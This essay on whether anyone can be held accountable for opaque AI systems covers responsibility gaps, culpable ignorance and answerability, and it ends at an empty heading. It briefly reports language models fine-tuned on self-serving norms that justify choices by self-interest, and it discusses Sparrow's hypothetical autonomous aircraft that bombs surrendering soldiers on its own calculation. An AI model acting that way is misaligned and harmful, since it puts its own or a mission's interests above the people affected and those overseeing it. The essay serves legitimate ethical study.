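# Accountability for opaque AI systems: can anyone answer for what no one can inspect?

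## What opacity, inspection and accountability mean

Employers, lenders, insurers and hospitals take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose workings few people, and sometimes no one, can follow. A system is opaque when the people who need to follow how it turns inputs into outputs cannot do so. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Many people suspect that opacity makes accountability impossible, and they often say that one cannot be responsible for what one cannot inspect. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued over versions of this claim since the 1990s.

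Suppose an employer buys a model to screen job applications. The developer, a software company, trained the model on past hiring decisions. The employer, who is the deployer, uses it to score each new application from 0 to 100 and interviews only the people above a cut-off. A woman who meets every advertised requirement scores 41 and is rejected with a form letter.

The applicant has her own application and the letter. She may not know that a model scored her, and she cannot see how anyone else fared. The employer has the score, the cut-off it chose and everybody's applications, so it can count whom it turns away, but it usually has neither the training data nor access to the model's internals. The developer has both and can rerun her application to get the same score of 41, but it may not know where the employer set the cut-off. A regulator starts with less information than any of them and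 depends on its legal power to demand documents and on staff who can understand them. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen define transparency in a way that suits this uneven knowledge. They hold that it is always of something, for some audience and for some purpose, and that the information has to be available, accessible, understandable and relevant. A note saying that the software had failed to read her degree would help the applicant a great deal, while a file containing the whole model would not help her at all.

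### Why people cannot follow the system

A simple scoring program might add two points for each year of experience and take off five for a missing certificate. Somebody wrote those rules and anybody can read them. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current software that handles text, contains no such list. Software first turns the application into a long row of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. Each unit in the network multiplies these by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f, for instance one that sets negative sums to zero:

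output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the score. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the network's scores with the decisions in the training data and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. What the network learns about career breaks is therefore spread across many weights, each of which also helps to process other things. Because f is nonlinear, the effect of a career break also depends on the rest of the application.

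In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses two terms from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard for what experts cannot explain about such a network. Training opacity means they cannot explain how the training data produced the weights, and inference opacity means they cannot explain why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. Hatherley notes that presenting the same training examples in a different order can produce a substantially different model. A developer could hand over every record it used and still be unable to explain why the model ended up with these weights rather than others.

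The form of the model is only one source of opacity. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning, which much of the later literature draws on, distinguishes it from deliberate secrecy by companies or states and from a lack of the technical skill needed to read code. All three can apply to a single rejection. The developer may refuse to tell the employer which parts of an application count. If it does send a technical report, the personnel department may not understand it. And the developer's own engineers may be unable to explain the 41.

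In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, Chesterman makes nearly the same distinctions and argues that the law has dealt with two of these obstacles before, since a court can order a company to disclose a secret and can call an expert to explain a complicated system. Neither remedy works for what he calls natural opacity, which arises when the system has learned its own way to reach a decision.

People disagree about how much of the opacity they meet in practice is of this stubborn kind. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay by the legal scholar Cofone, argues that secrecy does the most damage. Its example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists at STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast,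 and a Senate investigation found that denials of such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, the company reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to produce policies, training materials, staff performance records and documents on its internal AI review board. The reversal figure comes from a party to the case, and it is not the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Cofone's point still holds, because the company could have reported its appeal and reversal rates without revealing any code.

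Another account of opacity starts from the length of a computation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature they are. He was writing about scientific simulations, in which a computer takes so many steps that no person or group could go through and justify each one. A large network that scores an application fits this description well.

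Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition leaves open which elements are relevant. If we divide the computation into a few large pieces, a person can know what each one delivers, but if we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its results come about. This definition is more useful for the applicant, because a second computer could confirm every sum behind her 41 without helping her understand why she lost the interview. Since it makes opacity a matter of degree, it also allows a partial explanation to reduce it.

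Models get worse as the world changes and their training data goes out of date, so developers retrain them. Experts may then be unable to say why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. The applicant might have scored 70 if she had sent the same documents in March. The newer score is not necessarily more correct. Two employers' copies of the same product can also diverge if each copy learns from local data.

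Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, trace the problem to three situations. In the first, nobody has kept the relevant records. In the second, the records exist but are in another department or reach the user too late. In the third, the user has the records but can't use them because they are too technical or too long for the time available. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation, logging and monitoring for high-risk systems, and a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification". Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many smaller changes don't meet that threshold but still alter how a user should read the output.

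Companies could remove much of this opacity if they chose to. The developer can lift its secrecy, or lift it only for an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The employer can pay someone to interpret the technical report. Either can keep old versions and dated logs, though Hatherley suggests this is far from routine and reports that developers often don't revise their documentation when they update a model. No company can make a billion multiplications readable, and a saved copy of the March version would prove that the score had changed without explaining why. But the employer could have bought a short list of written rules instead of a large network, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

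### What an examiner can look at

Inspection here includes more than looking inside the model. An examiner can study any of five things, each relevant to the rejected application in a different way.

| Object of inspection | What it can show in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past recruiters seldom hired people with career breaks | Whether the model picked up that pattern |
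| Internals: weights and code | Which parts of the network respond to a career break, and how the score moves when an engineer alters them | Often, a reason in words that the applicant could contest |
| Behaviour | The score rises from 41 to 63 when the examiner removes the career break and changes nothing else; women pass less often than men | Why the break counts, and what the model does with inputs nobody tried |
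| Logs | The version in use that day, the text it received, the score, and whether a person looked at the application | Whether the score was a sound one |
| Development records | What the developer trained the model to predict, which tests it ran, which faults it knew of and what it told the employer | What happened in this one case |

An examiner with black-box access can only send a system inputs and read its outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine its internals. Neither term covers logs or development records, which may matter most in a dispute. In a hiring dispute, for example, the log might show that a file converter had dropped the applicant's degree, which would make the network's internals irrelevant. The development records might show that the developer trained the model to predict whom earlier recruiters had invited, while the employer believed it was buying a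 prediction of who would do the job well. Both findings concern what people did, and an examiner could reach either without understanding the model's weights.

Disclosure can also vary by audience. Cofone suggests giving the public totals of acceptances and refusals by group, giving regulators detailed validation studies, and giving source code only to independent auditors bound by confidentiality.

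### Who answers to whom, and for what

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) quotes his description of it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". The actor could be a defendant before a court or a company facing angry customers. One actor can have several forums. The employer in the example may owe an account to the applicant, to a regulator and to its own board, each about something different.

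Bovens describes settled practices, in which both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. Read strictly, this account would let an actor escape accountability by denying that it owed one, so Johnson amends it to treat accountability as a practice that can be partly established. When rejected applicants demand reasons and employers give none, the demand may still help create the norm that employers must give them. Johnson thinks writers on algorithms have worried too much about opacity and too little about who the actors and forums should be.

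The model is a poor candidate for the actor because it cannot pay damages or lose its post. Some models can produce text that reads like a justification, however, and Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, treat such a system as a "proxy actor" in an audit, while denying that it bears any guilt. They gave further training to three mid-sized language models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, using either the original rules or inverted, self-serving versions, and then presented them with dilemmas. In one group of dilemmas, the model acts as an administrator who discovers that favouritism has put an unqualified person ahead of a qualified one. Models trained on the inverted rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest, and an instruction placed before the dilemma could suppress this tendency or bring it out. The scenarios were artificial, but the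 justifications changed with how people trained and instructed the model, so an examiner who wants an account has reason to question those people as well.

What they have to answer for depends on the relationship. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Forensic accountability looks back at a harm or wrong to establish who caused it and what they owe the person who suffered it. Agent accountability arises when one party delegates a task to another and checks the work against the terms they agreed. The employer owes the rejected applicant forensic accountability. The developer and the head of recruitment both owe the employer agent accountability.

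An institution can be accountable in one sense and much less so in the other. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it and poorly to the people its decisions affect. The same could happen with a screening model that halves the cost of recruitment. The employer is satisfied and the developer keeps its contract, but nobody has anything to tell the applicant. If the employer then announces that its system is "fully accountable", that may be true of accountability to those who authorised the system but not of accountability to the applicant.

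In everyday talk, people also use "responsibility" for blameworthiness, answerability and liability without distinguishing them. A person is blameworthy if it would be fair to blame them. Most philosophers think this requires that the person had some control over what happened and either had some knowledge of it or should have known. Someone is answerable if they owe others an explanation or a justification, even if they did nothing wrong. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it without fault.

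Suppose the head of recruitment commissioned careful tests, found no problems and bought the model in good faith. Blame seems out of place, but she still has to explain to the applicant and to her own board why she relied on it, and the company may have to pay. If instead she ignored a clear warning from the developer, but the applicant missed the deadline for a claim, there is blame without liability. Lechterman reports a disagreement over how closely these notions are connected. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, writing about computers and accountability in 1996, thought that a person could be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine had done without being responsible for it.

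### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence about responsibility and inspection makes three claims. The excuse claim is that it is unfair to blame people for what a system does if they could not inspect it. Its best-known defence is Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. The oversight claim is that the forum (courts, regulators and the public) cannot make anyone answer for a system that the forum cannot inspect. The duty claim is that nobody may rely on a system they cannot inspect where a great deal is at stake.

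The excuse claim fails but the oversight claim holds when an employer has switched off its logs to save storage and never asked for test results. The employer cannot now find out why the applicant scored 41, but it caused its own ignorance and is not excused by it. The regulator has nothing to examine and cannot get a proper answer from the company, however much the company deserves blame.

The reverse is possible too. A junior recruiter who posts the rejection letters, with no access to the model and no say in its purchase, has a good excuse. Yet a law could oblige the employer to compensate any applicant who met the advertised requirements and got no interview, and no one would need to examine the model's internals to apply it. The Association for Computing Machinery takes a similar position in a statement of principles quoted by Johnson, which says institutions should be responsible for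 the decisions of the algorithms they use even if they cannot explain in detail how the results arise. How much this weakens the oversight claim depends on what "inspect" means. The claim looks too strong if inspecting a model means following its internals, but it is much harder to deny if checking records and test results counts, since a forum with no evidence can hardly question or judge.

Someone can also accept the oversight claim and reject the duty claim. Chesterman points out that regulators approve drugs on the strength of clinical trials even when nobody knows precisely how the drugs work. An employer might defend its model in the same way, or add that a human recruiter's mind is no easier to inspect, and still agree that regulators must see the model's trials. Chesterman doubts that success rates are enough for legal decisions, where people expect a judgement on their own case,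 and he leaves open the possibility that machines should not make some decisions at all. The two sides disagree partly about whether judging a job application is more like prescribing a drug or giving a verdict.

The duty claim and the excuse claim are in tension. If employers ought not to rely on an uninspectable model for decisions about people's livelihoods, then an employer that says "we could not see inside it" has admitted to breaking that duty. The excuse would still be open to people who had no choice about relying on the model, such as the recruiter who posted the letter.

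## The view that no one is to blame for what no one could foresee

The head of recruitment tested the model carefully and bought it in good faith, but had no way of knowing that it would give this applicant a score of 41. The developer's engineers did not know either. Most people would hesitate to blame any of them, and defenders of the excuse claim think that hesitation is correct.

Defenders of this view appeal to the control and knowledge conditions for blame, which philosophers discussed long before computers existed. The control condition excuses a driver who has her first seizure at the wheel and hits a parked car, because she could not have prevented it. The knowledge condition excuses a host who serves walnut cake to a guest whose allergy nobody has mentioned. He controls what he serves but does not know it is dangerous, though the condition would not excuse him if his ignorance were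 his own fault. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) adds causation and intention to these two conditions and reports that standard theories require most of the four.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual, he argues, transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it tells the operator what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, since everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. With a machine that goes on learning after the sale, nobody can write the manual. His argument runs roughly as follows:

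1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it.
2. She has control only if she knows the relevant facts and can predict the machine's behaviour well enough to choose among alternatives.
3. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict how it will behave in a given situation.
4. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for what it does.

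Most of the paper defends the third premise. A programmer who writes every line of a program can explain it, and any error is hers. She can still read and correct the stored rules of an expert system, which draws conclusions from written facts and rules. A neural network has only weights, which she can test but not read. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error while in use, reduces her control further because she cannot forbid errors without stopping the system from adapting.

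His examples are modest machines that changed their own settings after leaving the factory. A lift in an office tower adjusts itself to the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. A robot dog, an advanced version of one that Sony had sold since 1999, learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, adds the newer case of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where software assigns tasks to workers, checks the results and handles the pay. If the software wrongly refuses to pay a worker, that worker is in much the same position as the executive.

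Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines or accept what he calls a responsibility gap, in which it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic, because simple, checkable programs cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. He also thinks it unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, so he calls for new moral practices and laws. His paper rarely separates moral blame from legal liability.

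The argument applies less well to a screening model than to a self-adjusting lift. Many developers fix the model's weights before they sell it, so an employer can test it on a thousand old applications. The employer may not need the model either, since a short list of written rules could do the job. An employer that chose the model over an available, more predictable method controlled that choice, even if it could not foresee what the model would do.

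### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates for blame one at a time. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled their surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned and the orders were clear. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face war crimes charges.

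Sparrow sets aside cases in which a weapon's programmers were negligent. If the manufacturer warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who send it into battle anyway have taken on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices its programmers didn't predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

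Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and she answers for the people they kill. Sparrow grants the comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but rejects it for more autonomous ones, because armies want a weapon to pick its own targets so that it will be more accurate than a shell. If the weapon really does choose, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and she would be punished for a choice she didn't make.

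The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishing a machine would require it to suffer in a way that would trouble us if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to answer for what they do.

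Since a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons. He and Matthias agree that the gap exists but disagree about how to respond to it. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2015) made a related argument about criminal law, in which commanders and operators would escape direct responsibility except in rare cases of deliberate misuse, and programmers and manufacturers might not intend or even foresee the wrongful act. However, a person can be careless enough to deserve blame without having intended a crime.

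Sparrow's argument depends on a strong kind of autonomy, in which a machine acts on something like its own beliefs, desires and values. A model that scores one application at a time, against a cut-off the employer chose, is much closer to the artillery. His remarks about human oversight apply more directly to hiring. He describes a fighter pilot whose display marks each approaching object as friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing on an object the software marked wrongly. A recruiter who sees only "41" beside a name makes the final decision in the same limited sense.

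### What opacity adds to unpredictability

A thing can be unpredictable without being opaque. Nobody can predict the next roll of a die, but the odds are easy to work out, so a casino that loses on a roll cannot claim that the risk was hidden from it. A neural network is harder to reason about. As Matthias points out, an examiner can try test inputs but cannot see what information the network has stored or, more importantly, what information it lacks. For example, a screening model that has learned nothing useful about foreign degrees will still score applicants who hold them.

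Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opacity can deprive people of knowledge even when the system is right. In their example, an opaque system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. Her doctor has good evidence that the system is reliable and correctly believes its prediction. The three researchers ask whether he also knows that the prediction is correct.

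Schmidt and colleagues base their answer on the idea that knowledge is incompatible with luck. Many philosophers express this as a safety condition, under which a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. Someone who believes, before the draw, that her lottery ticket will lose is almost certainly right, but many philosophers would deny that she knows it. Schmidt and colleagues propose a version called Safety*, which they apply from the doctor's perspective. AI systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor cannot check whether this one has done so, and the stakes are high. From his perspective, his belief could easily have been false, so it is not knowledge, despite his evidence that the system usually works.

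The same reasoning would apply to the recruiter. Even with a well-tested model, she does not know that this applicant is unsuitable, and she cannot tell a mistaken score of 41 from a sound one. A simple program with written rules can also make mistakes, but she could read the rule that took off five points for a missing certificate and then find the certificate in the file. She cannot catch the error this way with an opaque system, so she has a better excuse for missing it.

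Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. But even if Schmidt and colleagues are right, their conclusion gives the excuse claim only limited support. The knowledge condition concerns whether a person knew, or should have known, of the risk she was taking. The host with the walnut cake had no reason to suspect a risk, but a doctor who realises that he does not know whether the advice is right does have a reason. If he acts on the advice without further precautions, he may be reckless rather than innocent.

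The value of a warning depends on whether the person warned can act on it. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) notes that professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI even where they cannot realistically question its output. It also describes a study in which trained pathologists, working under time pressure, sometimes dropped correct assessments in favour of mistaken advice from an AI system. If a hospital gives its pathologists neither the time nor the means to check such advice, the people who organised the work are more to blame than the pathologist.

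### Four gaps, and which of them inspection could close

Matthias and Sparrow were mostly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this culpability and describe three other kinds of responsibility that can be missing. They also deny that learning machines are the only cause of these gaps.

Their example of a culpability gap is a crash involving an automated car. Those involved include the driver, the carmaker, a software company, a supplier of machine learning, other drivers whose data the system uses, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The crash was avoidable, but none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone. Large bureaucracies produced such cases long before AI, and political theorists call this the problem of many hands. An inspection after the crash may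 show who contributed what and may uncover carelessness, but it comes too late to give anyone the foresight they lacked. An inspection before the car goes on sale can give them that foresight, and anyone who has read the findings can no longer plead ignorance of them.

A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their conduct to each other. For example, a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, or a recruiter cannot tell an applicant why she was rejected. Technical opacity and commercial secrecy both contribute directly to this gap. Inspection could close much of it if the recruiter receives the findings in words she can understand and repeat.

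Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens. Officials who met claimants in person once had a good deal of discretion, but much of it has passed to the engineers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who prepare the data. Many of them work for private contractors, whom voters cannot remove. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors in American states who could not or would not say why their welfare systems had failed. If the employer in the example were a city council, the applicant might also get no explanation. A right to inspect would help a great deal here, because contracts and office routines cause much of the trouble and governments can change both.

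Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy or well-being are not her concern. Other people know their duty but lack the training to carry it out, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Making a system open to inspection does not by itself close this gap in responsibility, since the manager could have every log and test result and never read them.

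### Who still defends the gap

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case in which leading theories assign people less responsibility for some harm than strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. On this definition, a philosopher can dispute a gap by finding overlooked responsibility, or by questioning the theory or the intuition.

*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) counts Matthias, Sparrow, Heather Roff and de Jong among the pessimists who think the problem resists a solution. It lists many more writers who believe they can close the gap or who doubt that it matters. Roff's version also concerns weapons. As Oimann and Tollon report it, she argues that autonomous weapons can act without direct human influence but lack the moral autonomy that responsibility requires, while the people who make and deploy them lack control.

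Oimann and Tollon trace the dispute to an older disagreement about what responsibility is. Some philosophers treat it as a fact about a person, which depends on capacities such as control and holds whether or not anyone blames her. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that practices such as resentment and gratitude make people responsible. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors in detail and found none who both sided with Strawson and believed in a responsibility gap. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because if practices settle who is responsible, a society can extend them to cover new machines.

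They also deny that "glass-boxing" a system, so that people can trace every link between cause and effect, would solve the problem. A complete causal history of the 41 would not establish who ought to answer for it. If they are right, the gap would remain even in a fully transparent system, so the inability to inspect a system cannot be the whole excuse. Transparency matters more in Matthias's argument. He makes control depend on prediction, so an inspection that improved people's predictions would restore some of their responsibility.

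### From one output to a kind of harm

Matthias's third premise concerns what a machine will do in a given situation, but ordinary blame seldom requires such specific foresight. We blame a driver who hits someone while reading messages because she could foresee the kind of harm she was risking, even though she could not predict whom she would hit, or where. Similarly, although nobody could predict that this applicant would score 41, anyone in the business could foresee that a screening model would reject some qualified people, and that one trained on past hiring decisions might repeat the habits of past recruiters.

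Matthias concedes some of this in his footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. He also discusses a system that looks for lung cancer in places where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms in return, which can cost healthy people money and cause them distress. Matthias says the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms, because he made the system err on the less dangerous side and its limits were known beforehand. But this programmer foresaw the false alarms and chose to accept them, so he cannot plead ignorance. He is blameless because his choice was reasonable. An employer that accepts wrongful rejections to save on interviews would need to defend its choice in the same way, with evidence about the errors and the alternatives.

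Matthias argues that such statistics do not help to settle who is responsible for an error, because even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. He is right that the employer cannot tell from an error rate which rejections are mistaken. But we do not excuse the driver with her phone, who has no such information either.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, who are not pessimists themselves, give a better reason for caution. Someone who goes on holiday knows that she might be mugged or that the plane might crash. If she plans the trip with due care, she is not responsible if either happens. Knowing that something could go wrong is therefore not enough to make a person responsible when it does. However, the example applies only to people who took due care, and the traveller was mainly risking her own safety, whereas the employer puts the applicant's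 livelihood at risk.

Other philosophers accept that careful people will sometimes be blameless and are not alarmed by it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and we accept this as long as the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, and that whether anyone can set such standards for AI is the question in dispute. They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who points out that AI can behave in ways that upset the law's usual assumptions about what a defendant could foresee.

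This reply is strongest in the case of the robot dog. Its maker could surely foresee that a moving robot might bump into a child, but perhaps not that it would learn to gallop to save its battery. Whether the maker has an excuse depends on how broadly we describe the harm, and Matthias gives no rule for choosing the description. This defence is weaker for the employer, because the applicant complains that the model rejected a qualified person, which is among the most ordinary mistakes any screening method can make.

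## The view that those who choose an opaque system answer for it

The employer chose to buy a model it could not inspect. Critics of the excuse claim start from that choice rather than from the score of 41. Some blame the employer for its own ignorance. Others hold that it owes the applicant an answer even if it did nothing wrong, and still others deny that such systems are as opaque as their owners say.

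### Blame for one's own ignorance

In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know the treatment is dangerous because he never read the recent issue of his medical journal that explained the danger. Smith separates two acts in such cases. In the first, the "benighting act", a person passes up a chance to learn something or makes it harder to learn. In the second, he does wrong without realising it. His ignorance would normally excuse the second act, but we trace the blame back to the first, when he could still have avoided being ignorant.

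The head of recruitment might have signed the contract in January, knowing that the developer would disclose neither its training data nor the model's weights. When the model gives the applicant a 41 in March, no one on her staff can tell whether the score is mistaken. In January she could have bought a set of written rules, kept a recruiter to read the rejected applications, or refused to sign without test results. Unless she had a good reason for doing none of these, her staff's ignorance in March is her fault. She has even less of an excuse than Smith's doctor, because she knew her staff would be unable to check the scores, while he did not know what he was missing.

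She also has a better excuse than the doctor in another respect. He could have learned what he needed to know with an hour's reading, but no amount of reading would have told her why the network produces a 41. We can fairly blame her only for what she could have found out, or for buying the model at all. But she could have found out a good deal without seeing the network's internals. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites a finding by the American employment regulator that a system in 2020 automatically rejected qualified women over 54 and men over 59. Anyone could have discovered this by submitting the same application twice with different birth dates.

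Hilbert proposes grading each party's fault by what it "knew or should have known". Somebody always chooses what a model should optimise, which data it learns from and where to use it. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker chooses the faces and their weighting, though not how the die lands, and so answers for the risks those choices create. On this view, a developer that knew its model marked people down for career breaks and sold it without a warning was reckless, while one that never checked was negligent. An investigator can use the chain of choices to decide whom to question, but it cannot establish fault by itself, since careful developers also choose objectives and data.

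Tracing blame back in this way risks a well-known regress. The earlier act must itself be blameworthy, so either the person knew at the time that she was doing something wrong, or we have to look for a still earlier fault. If the head of recruitment sincerely believed the developer's salesman, for example, we have to ask whether she was at fault for believing him. Some philosophers conclude that we can seldom blame anyone for acting in ignorance. Others stop the regress by asking what we can reasonably expect of someone in her position, whatever she believed. The regress is usually short when a system is opaque, because buyers tend to know from the start that they cannot inspect it.

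### When the model was the better choice

The best reply to this argument is that buying the model may have been the right thing to do. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply, and careful tests suggest that the recruiters would wrongly turn away 300 of them and the model only 200. If the head of recruitment chooses the model for that reason, she is not careless. Yet 200 people still lose their interviews, including some whom the recruiters would have invited. When we trace the blame for their rejections back to the purchase, we find no fault there. Defenders of the responsibility gap can say that these are the cases they had in mind.

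The reply is a sound defence against blame, but an employer who gives it is justifying a choice rather than pleading ignorance, like the programmer in Matthias's cancer example who accepted more false alarms. An employer that ran no tests cannot use this defence, even if its model is equally good.

The comparison must also cover the whole procedure. *Accuracy is not all you need!* argues that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to final outcomes, because the model works within a larger arrangement of people and rules, and that difficulties with oversight often make outcomes worse even when the model is the more accurate part. Suppose rejected applicants complain. The recruiters reread the files and reverse 150 of their 300 mistakes, but nobody knows what to look for in the model's 200, and staff reverse only 10. That leaves 150 qualified people without an interview under the recruiters and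 190 under the model. These figures are invented, and with a good appeals process the model could still leave fewer, but an employer that compares only first decisions has not shown that it chose the better option.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Suppose the employer did make the full comparison and the model won. The applicant may still feel that somebody owes her more than a form letter. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defends that feeling. He understands responsibility as answerability, so he expects a responsible person to give her reasons and not just report what happened, as an eyewitness would. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

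1. She caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. She had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that type.

Neither condition requires foresight or fault, so Kiener calls this answerability strict. His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver taking every reasonable care runs over a child. He could not have foreseen the accident, but he caused it, and anyone who drives has a duty to guard against accidents. Kiener holds that the child's parents may ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and that he owes them a reply. He may only need to say that he did his best, that it was not enough and that the rest was beyond his control.

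David Shoemaker, by contrast, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. Since there was nothing wrong with the driver's judgement, Shoemaker does not count him as answerable for the death. Kiener defends his view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who has good reason to take his children to the beach but cannot go today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver can no longer protect the child, but he can do the next best thing and answer to the parents. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases and does not claim to have proved it. A critic could agree that the driver should speak to the parents but argue that decency,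 rather than responsibility, requires it.

Accidents with AI usually have many causes. In one of Kiener's examples, a car's software makes it speed up because its sensors register a brief gap in the fog as a clear road. The owner has fitted tyres with less grip, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener argues that the software's engineer and the car's owner are both answerable for the whole crash, because each contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes.

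The applicant's rejection has the same structure. The developer's model scored her at 41 and the employer set its cut-off higher than that. Either could have got her an interview by choosing differently, so both owe her an answer. A recruiter who would have rejected her if the model had let her through does not owe her an answer for this rejection, because his opinion played no part in it. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong the duty to answer is and whom the applicant should approach first, but on Kiener's view even a small contribution makes someone answerable.

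Kiener concludes that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. The applicant cannot question every engineer, tester, manager and official, and picking out a few arbitrarily would be unfair. He suggests that somebody in a suitable position can solve this problem by voluntarily declaring that she takes responsibility, which permits others to hold her to it.

His second condition covers more people than it appears to, because he assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has a duty to guard against its usual harms. That seems right for the developer and the head of recruitment but excessive for the junior recruiter who posts the letters. He also does not refute the excuse claim, which is about blame. He agrees that the lorry driver is blameless and denies only that a blameless person has no further obligations.

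Many people want someone to blame, and Kiener asks why they need to blame anyone. A responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is missing and we need it, which is why nobody complains of one in the movements of the planets. He thinks that once people reliably answer to those they have harmed, we no longer need blame unless their answers reveal a fault. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to punish people who are not at fault. In Sparrow's example, the families of the bombed soldiers may want a trial, but trying a commander who took every precaution would not give them a guilty person.

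This view is less convincing when nobody has yet established whether there was a fault. We know that the lorry driver was careful because that is part of the example. The applicant does not know whether the employer tested anything, and a careless employer would also say that it had done its best. She needs evidence, and someone with the power to demand it. Kiener believes that having to answer would encourage people to take care, but he offers no evidence that companies become more careful when they only have to explain themselves.

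### Inscrutability as bad engineering

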